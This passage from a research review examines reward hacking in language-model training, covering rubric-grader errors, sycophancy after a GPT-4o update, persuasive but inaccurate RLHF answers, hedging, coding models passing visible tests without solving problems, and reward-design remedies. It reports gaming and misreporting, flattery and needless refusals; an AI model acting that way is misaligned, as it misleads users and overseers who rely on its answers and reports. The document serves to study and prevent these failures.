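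Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens by training agents in small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second, randomly chosen reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. A fall was less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was smaller. The 19.3% figure depends on the environments and proxies they chose, and none of the experiments involved a language model, so it isn't an estimate of how often chatbots fail. But the experiments show that an inaccurate reward often doesn't cause such a fall, even under strong optimisation.

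Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping training early, which requires a reliable upper bound on the angle. Training stops when the proxy is rising too slowly per step to guarantee that the true reward is still rising. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can know in advance where optimisation will turn harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit on optimisation. They consider strong Goodhart the plausible default. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured and the absence of a fall in four out of five experiments suggest that this is too pessimistic for ordinary training, but neither result covers a reward that omits something important.

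### What each account predicts

If the damage comes from leaving an attribute out of the reward, training should reduce that attribute across many prompts and replace it with something the reward model favours, such as advice or confidence. The reduction can begin with ordinary answers, long before any score becomes extreme, and should stop once the attribute can fall no further. The trained policy can end up worse than the starting model. More raters or a larger reward model would help only if they gave the attribute some weight, and a large enough weight should restore it.

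If heavy-tailed error is the cause, the failures should be concentrated among the highest-scoring answers and have little in common except that the reward model scores them too highly. Giving any one attribute more weight wouldn't help much. A second reward model with unrelated errors should catch many of these failures, whereas it would miss an omitted warning if its training data also lacked informative pairs. As long as the errors are unrelated to quality, the policy should lose its gains but do no worse than the starting model. That wouldn't count as reward hacking under the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires a policy to do worse than the one it started from.

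A reward model that gives too much weight to confidence fits neither account exactly. It can drive out warnings even if it doesn't leave them out of the reward, and this would look like omission because the same attribute disappears across many prompts. The two accounts lead to different predictions when a warning neither makes the answer sound less sure nor takes up space that could earn reward. Training should then leave the warning in if the reward model overvalues confidence or merely omits warnings, but should still remove it if the reward model gives warnings themselves a negative weight.

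## Whether neglect accounts for the reward hacking that has been observed

Documented reward hacking has at least four causes. The reward may leave out an attribute that matters, or it may give too much weight to a visible cue such as length. The grader, whether a person or a model, may misread the answers. A policy may also pass an automated test without doing the task. Only an attribute that the reward omits or underweights, or that the grader can't see, counts as neglected. Training runs often combine several causes, so the most informative studies change one and hold the others fixed.

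### Grader errors and gaps in the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by researchers at Scale AI, separates two of these causes. Each question in the study had its own rubric of weighted criteria, such as naming three symptoms of a disease. A language model marked each criterion as met or not met in each answer, and the reward was the share of the rubric's total weight marked as met.

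If a rubric for the paracetamol question has no criterion about cold remedies, even a perfect grader would give the warning no credit, because the rubric has a gap. If the rubric has that criterion but the grader marks it as met for an answer that only advises reading the packet, the grader has made an error.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. They ran each training twice, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. They then compared the graders with a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that took no part in training. GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, agreed on 92% of both. The panel is imperfect, but it agreed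 with medical and science experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another.

The panel graded the same answers against the same rubrics as the training grader, so any difference in reward came from the grader. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and calculated an exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

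With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with two and four times as many parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak grader, showed the same rise of about 25 points.

The trend in this rate is more informative than its level. A policy writes a slightly different answer each time, so a careless grader will give some false new credits by chance. But the rate also rises when real improvement slows, even if the number of false credits stays the same.

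A similar split appears on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The weakly graded policy improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450 while its training reward kept rising. The strongly graded policy reached 0.316. On this measure, grader error wasted much of the training, but both policies still finished above their starting score, so this would not be reward hacking under the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

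The researchers also had language models sort 53,447 false credits by type. In 36% of them, the grader gave credit though the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. In one subtype, 17% of the total, the answer contained the main claim but lacked a required reason, contrast or qualifier. Some of these must be missing caveats, so a grader can neglect a caveat even when the rubric asks for it. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same.

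### What better grading did not fix

To look for gaps in the rubric, the researchers had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader with answers from the original model, once using the rubric and once without it. Both comparisons produced a majority winner on 432 of 500 questions. Of these, the panel chose the trained policy's answer on 373 (86%) when using the rubric, but chose the original model's answer on 355 (82%) without it.

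The panel also scored each answer without the rubric, rating five dimensions and overall quality from 1 to 7. The last column of the table shows how the scores changed when the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Dimension | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
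| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The rubrics' weights may explain why only completeness clearly improved. In a language model's classification of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers or a clear style. Only 8.6% went to verified correctness and to things an answer should avoid. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "correct or avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Human-written HealthBench rubrics give 76.1% of their weight to the first group and 22.5% to the second, and quality dropped less on those questions, although the policy had not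 trained on them.

This looks like the damage that the theorem on incomplete proxies predicts. The losses appeared on most questions and came with gains in what the reward counted. However, the rubrics did include correctness, with 3.6% of the weight, in criteria such as one requiring that an answer contain no medically incorrect statements.

That kind of criterion protects correctness less than its weight suggests, because the grader can only mark it as met or not met. Once an answer contains one false statement, further false statements don't lower its score on that criterion. The original model met the correctness criteria only 36% of the time, so many of its answers had already lost that credit.

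The results for caveats differed from those for correctness. Criteria for safety disclaimers had 8.4% of the weight, and the policy went from meeting 25.6% of them to meeting 60.4%, the largest gain of any category. Yet the panel's safety score, which accounts for missing caveats, fell slightly. The researchers note that a policy can satisfy such criteria by adding boilerplate. If that happened here, rewarding caveats produced more of them without making the answers safer.

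The panel's instructions may have exaggerated the loss of quality. They told the judges to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors, not their rate. An answer with 20 claims and one minor error scores about 5, while an answer three times as long with the same error rate has three errors and scores about 3. When the policy met more of the "contain" criteria on a question, its answers tended to have more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but not a higher share of false ones (−0.01). At least some of the drop in factual correctness therefore comes from longer answers rather than less reliable statements.

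The four training runs give a rough idea of how much each cause contributed. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall score fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. If the runs in each field differed only in grader error, the weak grader's extra errors account for 58% of the loss in medicine and 81% in science. Grader error's true share is probably higher, because the strong grader also made mistakes. But the researchers ran each configuration only once, and they call their evidence about the rubrics correlational. They suggest changing the weights or adding criteria against specific faults next, which would test whether the rubrics caused the remaining loss.

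### Longer answers

With the strong grader, the medical policy's answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. With the weak grader, they became 4.1 times as long. Science answers became 1.6 times as long with the strong grader and 2.4 times as long with the weak one. Training did not reward length itself, but a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On a given question, longer answers tended to meet more of the "contain" criteria (a correlation of 0.53) but not more of the "correct or avoid" criteria (−0.005).

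Suppose an extra paragraph has a 30% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5% of the rubric, and a 10% chance of introducing the answer's first false claim, which would fail a criterion worth 3.6%. On average, the paragraph gains 1.5 percentage points of reward and loses 0.36, so the policy has an incentive to add it. If the answer already contains a false claim, another one loses no further reward.

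One can describe this reward as giving coverage too much weight or conciseness too little. When two attributes compete for space, a policy's best answer depends on their relative weights, so doubling the weight on coverage has the same effect as halving the weight on conciseness. The two descriptions do suggest different fixes. A developer could reduce the reward for each extra fact or subtract points for unnecessary text.

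Excess weight describes reward hacking better than neglect does when the reward counts length directly. DeBERTa, the older reward model that ranked mathematics answers by length, would reward a policy for padding its answers even if the padding met no criterion. This can happen without raters ignoring anything, because a reward model can learn to reward length itself when longer answers are usually better.

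More accurate graders should reduce length inflation when the extra text earns false credit. The rubric experiment fits this, since answers grew less with the strong grader in both fields. Preventing the remaining growth would require changing the rubric or adding an explicit length penalty. Such a penalty can go too far, as it does in the newer reward models that penalise padded but correct mathematics.

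### A grader that could not see the story

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that RLHF made language models better at convincing human evaluators but not more accurate. They trained the models on programming problems and on questions about long stories. In the story task, the model picked one of two possible answers and argued for it. On their account, the behaviour emerged from a standard training process, without anyone intending to train a deceptive model.

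Other researchers later examined the code and disputed that last point. The policy saw only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of each story. The researchers had GPT-4o check these shortened stories, and it rated nearly nine in ten as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model saw the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story, so it could not tell a true argument from an invented one and could only reward arguments that sounded right. When the researchers reran the original setup, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

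They then repeated one of the story experiments with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can process much longer texts. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story and asked the policy to reason before choosing. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to about 70%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains the lack of learning, but the fall in accuracy also depended on something else in the original setup, such as the older model or the prompts.

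Wen and colleagues replied that they had included the flaws on purpose, because human raters with limited time can't check a long story either and training systems often shorten text. They stood by their description of the behaviour as unintended because they had not prompted the models to deceive or directly rewarded deception, but they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

The critics' rerun weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this behaviour, but it covered only one setting. Their doubts about the programming task come from reading its code, which they found cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They didn't repeat the human study, and its findings have been neither reproduced nor refuted.

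In either reading, the case supports the idea that neglect can cause reward hacking. The reward model couldn't detect correctness, so it gave correctness no weight of its own, and the policy learned to be persuasive instead. The dispute is about whether real graders are equally unable to detect correctness. The crowdworkers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found only about a fifth of the factual errors that the researchers did, but unlike this reward model, the crowdworkers could look facts up.

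### Changing the mix of reward signals

Companies seldom publish enough detail about their products to show what caused a failure. OpenAI gave a partial account after an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.

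OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

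Changing the weights of two reward signals can reverse an incentive even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal takes 0.4 points off a flattering answer and user feedback adds 0.8. If feedback has a fifth of the total weight, flattery loses 0.16 points overall, but if it has half, flattery gains 0.2. Flattery is rewarded once feedback has more than a third of the weight.

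By this account, candour lost influence because the developer added a competing signal. That is a form of neglect, since an important attribute ended up with too little weight, but OpenAI doesn't suggest that raters had overlooked candour or that it was rare. Thumbs ratings may also have encouraged neglect, because a user who rates a single answer can't compare it with a franker one that the model might have given.

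OpenAI's tests also missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The lack of such a test allowed the update to reach the public, but it didn't cause the behaviour.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increased use of the word "goblin" to excess weight on a visible cue. Use of the word rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, mostly in metaphors. The company had trained the model to adopt a playful "Nerdy" personality on request. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

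OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with these words higher. The words then spread to answers without that personality. One likely reason is that developers reused the model's outputs as training examples, so each round of training made the words more common.

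This is the reverse of the loop that Casper and colleagues described, in which undervalued features gradually disappear. Here an unusual feature received too much credit and became more common. An uncommon attribute can evidently influence a reward strongly. It is less clear that this counts as reward hacking, because OpenAI reports no measure of whether the answers became worse, beyond complaints about an annoying quirk.

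### Hacking with nothing left out

Neglect can't explain reward hacking in experiments where the reward includes the harmed attribute at full strength. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Discretizing Reward Models* how such hacking can occur when a reward model is oversensitive, meaning that it gives different scores to equally good answers.

A request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, which has several correct answers, illustrates the problem. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, though both are correct. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, scored −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

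Such differences can matter even if the reward model never ranks a worse answer above a better one. Suppose each step up in quality adds one point, and irrelevant features add or subtract less than half a point. Every better answer then scores above every worse one, so the model would get a perfect score on a benchmark that compares better answers with worse ones. But two equally good answers will almost always receive different scores, and a policy can learn to add the irrelevant features that raise its score.

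The training algorithm can magnify these differences. It compares several answers to one question and, as Viswanathan and colleagues note, uses each answer's reward relative to the others, adjusted for scale. Suppose four of eight answers are right, and being right is worth three points. Each right answer is then one standard deviation above the average. If all eight are right and four contain a hedge worth 0.2 points, each hedged answer is also one standard deviation above the average, so a tiny preference affects training as strongly as a large one.

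Viswanathan and colleagues tested the effect by planting a preference for hedging in a reward model's training pairs. In either 80% or 90% of the pairs, one answer followed the instructions correctly and the other did not. In the rest, both answers were equally correct, but the label favoured the one that used words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, on the reward model's scores.

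The policy at first got better at following instructions, but its performance declined as training went on. With 20% of pairs favouring hedges, it hedged more and more instead of doing the task. Asked a riddle whose expected answer was a casino, it ended up attaching "possibly" to almost everything it wrote. With 10%, its performance still declined, but it over-hedged less obviously.

Their remedy was to estimate how uncertain each score was and give the same whole-number reward to answers whose scores were too close to tell apart. The policy then hedged less and kept its ability to follow instructions. This method adds no information about correctness, so the original decline must have come largely from the small score differences it removed. The method also helped with existing reward models on a mixture of mathematics, instruction-following and general prompts. It beat the raw scores by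 more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and showed no significant loss in the other 14. All of these experiments used the same starting model and training algorithm.

The planted preference was also unusual in favouring hedges, which the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalise. The experiment shows that even a minority preference for a superficial feature can displace correctness, but not that real policies are becoming too hesitant.

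Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on an AI judge's rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a particular feature in the answer. They tried four features (certain words, a fixed format, a blessing, and praise of the answer itself), each on a set of instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench. The ordinary quality score stayed in the reward, so nothing had been omitted from it.

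The policy began exploiting the bonus in six of the eight runs. Three of these were on instruction following, and in all three the score on a separate test fell from 31.7 to between 23.7 and 27.3, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 33.3. On HealthBench, the self-praise bonus lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1. With the other two features, the policy still improved on its starting score, but by less than it did without a bonus. The four runs in which the score fell therefore meet even the strict definition of reward hacking.

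The policy began to exploit some features much sooner than others. Wang and colleagues measured how often each feature occurred in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 training steps. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy began to exploit it only after about 460 steps. It began to exploit features that were about equally common in both kinds of answer much earlier, in one case after 68 steps. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

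Of the two runs without reward hacking, one gave a bonus for blessings in instruction-following answers and the other for the fixed format in HealthBench answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were so rare in those answers that the policy would have needed much longer to discover them. If so, rarity can delay reward hacking, because a policy can't learn to repeat something it never tries. But this is the rarity of the feature that the policy exploits, whereas the hypothesis concerns the rarity of the attribute that gets harmed.

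### Rewards that ignore correctness, and tests with no rater

Some rewards deliberately leave out the attribute that matters most. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares rewards for models that answer questions about images. In one test, which used questions about charts, the reward checked only the format of the answer. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

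Accuracy still rose slightly, though, so omitting it sacrificed potential improvement but did no visible damage. This fits the earlier argument that damage requires competition, because a correct answer can take the required format as easily as a wrong one. The same paper reports that other exploitable rewards did make models systematically worse, for example by leading them to refuse harmless requests.

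In programming, the grader is often a set of automated tests, and no rater weighs one attribute against another. A program can pass the tests it is shown without solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measures how many of the programs that pass the visible tests do so by cheating. The trained models also cheated on HumanEval and, less often, on LeetCode, which has harder problems. The paper suggests that harder problems make cheating harder to carry out. The gap between passing the tests and solving the problem comes from what the tests check, so no theory about how people weigh attributes is needed to explain it, even though one could say that the visible tests leave out whether the program works in general.

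### Whether the harmed attributes seldom varied

None of these cases shows that an attribute had too little weight because it seldom differed between the answers being compared. The table gives the cause that best fits each case and what is known about how much the harmed attribute varied in the training comparisons.

| Case | What training harmed | Likely main cause | Spread of the harmed attribute |
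|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, weak grader | Overall quality | Grader error, with gaps in the rubric | Not measured |
| Same study, strong grader | Conciseness, relevance and factual correctness | Gaps in the rubric and excess weight on coverage | Not measured |
| Wen and colleagues | Accuracy, which failed to improve | A grader that couldn't see the story | High |
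| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Candour | A changed mix of reward signals | Not reported |
| Creature words (OpenAI) | Suitability of the style | Excess weight on a visible cue | Not reported |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Following instructions | Small score differences between equally good answers | High by design |
| Wang and colleagues | Task quality | Excess weight on a visible cue | Not reported |
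| *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, format-only reward | Little or nothing | Correctness left out of the reward | Not reported |
| *Countdown-Code* | Genuine solutions | Exploitation of the tests | No comparisons by raters |

The two cases marked "high" count against low spread as a general explanation. Each story question had one right and one wrong option, and the policy chose the right one about half the time, so correctness varied about as much as a yes-or-no attribute can. In the experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues, correctness varied more than any other attribute, differing between the answers in 80% or 90% of the reward model's training pairs. The policy still gave up correctness for an attribute that differed in 10% or 20% of pairs.

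Sycophancy doesn't look like a rare attribute either. OpenAI gives no figures, but agreement with the user was among the best predictors of raters' choices in the preference data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, and it could not have predicted them if it had hardly varied.

The rubric study is harder to classify. Before training, the model met 36% of the correctness criteria and 59% of the criteria about other things to avoid, so these attributes varied a good deal between questions, but the hypothesis concerns variation between answers to the same question. Low variation of that kind also couldn't have reduced the weights in the rubrics, because those weights weren't estimated from comparisons of answers.

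Low spread could still have mattered during training. The algorithm compared 16 answers to each question, and a criterion that all 16 meet or all 16 fail does not change the policy, however large its weight. If nearly every long medical answer contains at least one false statement, all 16 would usually fail a criterion that forbids false statements, and that criterion would not train the policy to make fewer. The researchers could check this by counting how often the 16 answers split on each criterion. If the answers seldom split on the correctness criteria but often split on the criteria for facts, the rubric study would be the first of these cases in which low spread helped cause the damage.

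## What happens when the neglected attributes are scored separately

If training damages an attribute because the reward gives it too little weight, scoring it separately and rewarding high scores should reduce the damage. Relabelling comparisons, reweighting an AI judge and removing a direction from a reward model all correct a scorer that has already learned from overall verdicts. Other researchers change what the scorer learns from by collecting a judgement of each attribute, writing penalties for particular faults, or building comparisons around one criterion. Most report gains on some measure, but the extra scores often left part of the damage.

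### Five ratings instead of one verdict

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that NVIDIA built from separate ratings of five attributes. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored 21,362 answers, two for each of 10,681 prompts. They rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness (its overall quality), correctness, coherence, complexity of language, and verbosity. At least three people scored each answer, and two more were added if the first three's helpfulness scores differed by more than two points.

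The instructions to raters cover cases like the long paracetamol answer, which contains nothing false but lacks a warning. An answer earns 4 for correctness only if no necessary detail is missing, and a small omission lowers the score to 3. Raters could also tick one box if key information was missing and another if they couldn't verify the facts. A rater who followed these instructions would have to look for omissions, which an overall verdict doesn't require.

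The reward model learns to predict the five ratings themselves, which preserves the size of each difference. Training on wins and losses can penalise a good answer that narrowly lost as much as a very bad one, as *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) points out. A developer then multiplies each predicted rating by a weight and adds up the results. The table shows the ratings and the weights NVIDIA used when it tested its 70-billion-parameter reward model.

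| Attribute | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Agreement between raters | Correlation with helpfulness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.06 | −0.40 |

Coherence varies the least of the five attributes, and its ratings cluster at the top of the scale. If the scores are whole numbers, its mean of 3.64 implies that at least 64% of answers received the full 4 points.

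The correlation between coherence and helpfulness was 0.50 in HelpSteer2, down from 0.63 in the original HelpSteer dataset, whose answers came from a weaker model. A correlation can fall because scores vary less, even if raters give coherence the same weight. The published figures imply that each extra point of coherence went with 0.81 extra points of helpfulness in the old dataset and 0.97 in the new one. Raters seem to have penalised incoherence at least as much as before, but they came across it less often. These figures are only a rough guide to the weight raters gave coherence, because they don't adjust for correctness and incoherent answers may often be wrong as well.

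When NVIDIA scored the attributes separately, it gave coherence more than half the weight it gave correctness. But it chose the weights by searching for those that worked best on RewardBench, the benchmark on which it then reported the reward model's accuracy, so the reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high.

The reward model chose the better answer in 88.8% of RewardBench comparisons. The same language model scored 73.9% when NVIDIA trained it on HH-RLHF and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer. Separate ratings can't explain the gap between 66.1% and 88.8%, because both HelpSteer datasets rate the same five attributes. The newer dataset had more raters per answer and better answers to rate, and NVIDIA discarded about half of the ratings it collected, partly to improve agreement among raters.

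NVIDIA also trained chatbots with the reward model, giving weight only to helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Reinforcement learning raised the score on MT Bench, a test of general helpfulness graded by GPT-4, from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model avoids common falsehoods, the score fell from 0.60 to 0.56, although correctness had the largest weight in the reward. The researchers suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, so the model may have become worse at the format rather than less truthful. When they used the same weighted score to pick the best and worst of ten answers and trained on those pairs, the TruthfulQA score stayed at 0.63, so the weights alone don't explain the fall.

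### Weights that depend on the question

With fixed weights, a warning is worth as much in a reply about the history of aspirin as in one about a safe dose. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, let the weights vary with the question. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 scores taken from eight sets of ratings, some by people and some by GPT-4. The scores include correctness, truthfulness, honesty and safety. A small network called a gate reads the question, but not the answer, and produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is

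$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big(r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}\big)$$

where $r_k$ is the answer's score on attribute $k$ and $g_k(x)$ is the weight the gate gives that attribute for question $x$. Most of the scores rise with verbosity, and weights that can't be negative would pass this bias on to the reward. The researchers therefore subtract some of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset.

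On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry reward model whose frozen network it reuses. It gained most on reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and on difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8), and lost a little on easy chat questions (99.4 to 96.9). The added layers learned from their own rating and preference data, so the separate scores may not account for the whole gain. Wang, Xiong and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with ArmoRM, so it's unclear whether these gains would hold when a chatbot is optimised against it.

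The gate also learned its weights from ordinary preference pairs, so the importance of each attribute still comes from overall verdicts, even though the ratings of each attribute are new information. If raters overlooked the warning about cold remedies, their verdicts would not train the gate to give more weight to safety or correctness on questions about medicines.

ArmoRM is also the reward model that stated confidence badly misled in the experiment by Leng and colleagues, even though its scores include truthfulness, honesty and correctness. One likely reason is that all 19 scores come from the same internal representation of the answer, so a confident tone could raise several of them at once. ArmoRM's correction for verbosity does not correct for confident tone.

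A gate also makes neglect harder to find. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for examining reward models, points out that ArmoRM's effective weights change with the prompt, so any single direction would misrepresent its reward. A developer checking how much ArmoRM values warnings would have to repeat the check for each kind of question.

### Weighting scores by how widely they spread

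Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, set the weights without learning or searching for them. They had an AI judge, Llama3-70B, score about 70,000 pairs of answers from 0 to 1 on each of ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule they then calculated the entropy of the scores,

$$H = -\sum_z p_z \log p_z$$

where $p_z$ is the share of answers that received score $z$. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same score and highest if all scores are equally common. It differs from the standard deviation. A rule that gives half the answers 0 and half 1 has the largest possible standard deviation but an entropy of only 0.69, while a rule that spreads its scores evenly over ten levels has an entropy of 2.3.

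Rules with higher entropy predicted human preferences less accurately. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on another safety dataset, and it was similar with a smaller judge and with 20 rules. The researchers' method, ENCORE, therefore weights each rule in proportion to $e^{-H/2}$, where $H$ is the rule's entropy.

ENCORE scored 88.5 on RewardBench's safety questions, compared with 85.5 for equal weights and 86.0 for a learned gate. About three quarters of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tests, which checks whether the scorer prefers refusals of requests that a model should decline. The score on that test rose from 79.4 to 91.9. Most of the rest came from requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, where the score rose from 70.4 to 72.4, so the gain didn't come from rewarding refusals indiscriminately.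 No policy was trained on the reward.

This finding doesn't justify giving a rare attribute less weight. Suppose a rule scores 1 for answers with a needed warning and 0 for those without, and 98% of answers score 1. Its entropy is about 0.1, so ENCORE would give it about three times the weight of a rule whose scores spread evenly over ten levels. The correlation can't hold for the rarest attributes, though. In the paper, a rule counts as accurate on a pair only if it scores the preferred answer strictly higher, so a rule that ties on 98% of pairs can't be more than 2% accurate. Li and colleagues consider near-constant scores unlikely from a capable judge, and suggest they could reflect a confident judgement that every answer meets the standard.

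According to the theorem behind ENCORE, high-entropy rules receive almost no weight in Bradley-Terry training, but the proof assumes that such rules score good and bad answers alike. High-entropy rules don't have to do this. If the quality of answers varied evenly from 0 to 1, a rule that measured it perfectly would have maximum entropy and rank every pair correctly. The case for ENCORE therefore rests on the measured correlation, which may reflect the judge's uncertainty about certain rules. If so, the method will take weight away from attributes that are hard to judge, and could neglect important ones such as factual accuracy, which AI judges have difficulty scoring.

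### Why a sum pays most for the cheapest criteria

The Scale AI study traced some of the damage in rubric training to gaps in the rubrics and to the balance of their weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds that how a reward combines the criteria matters even when their wording stays the same. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions. An AI judge checked each criterion, and the reward added up the results. They then measured coverage, the score on rubrics of the kind used in training, and appropriateness, the score on criteria written by practising clinicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both.

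Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria.

When the reward is a sum of criterion scores, each criterion adds its points however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink fluids can add as much as a correct decision about whether the patient needs urgent care, and the policy can already write the reminder. The researchers measured this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion penalised it.

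Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go next. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has four criteria worth a point each, and the policy meets three easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. If each criterion were scored separately and the points added up, improving on any of them by ten percentage points would earn 0.1 points on average. Under group scoring, if success on each criterion is independent, the same improvement earns 0.06 points on an easy criterion and 0.29 on the hard one. An answer also loses a group's points if it triggers the group's failure clause, for example by delaying urgent care.

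The table shows the results for several versions of the reward, averaged over three training runs each.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of the criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with half the limit on answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
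| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing the weights or shortening the answers had almost no effect. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and having the judge read the whole list and give one score recovered slightly more. So in medicine, scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores did the most damage. In science, where the criteria ask for things such as derivations, grouping them without rewording or having the judge give one score recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

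ProRubric still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's, so most of the damage done by the ordinary sum remained. ProRubric adds its group scores together, so the policy can still gain by adding material for another group. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, and two AI judges that saw no rubric disagreed about whether the trained model was better than the untrained one. ProRubric beat the ordinary sum by 1.3 points averaged over seven benchmarks, but trailed it by 61.1 to 62.9 on ResearchQA, which tests answers to research questions and rewards breadth.

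### Penalties discovered during training

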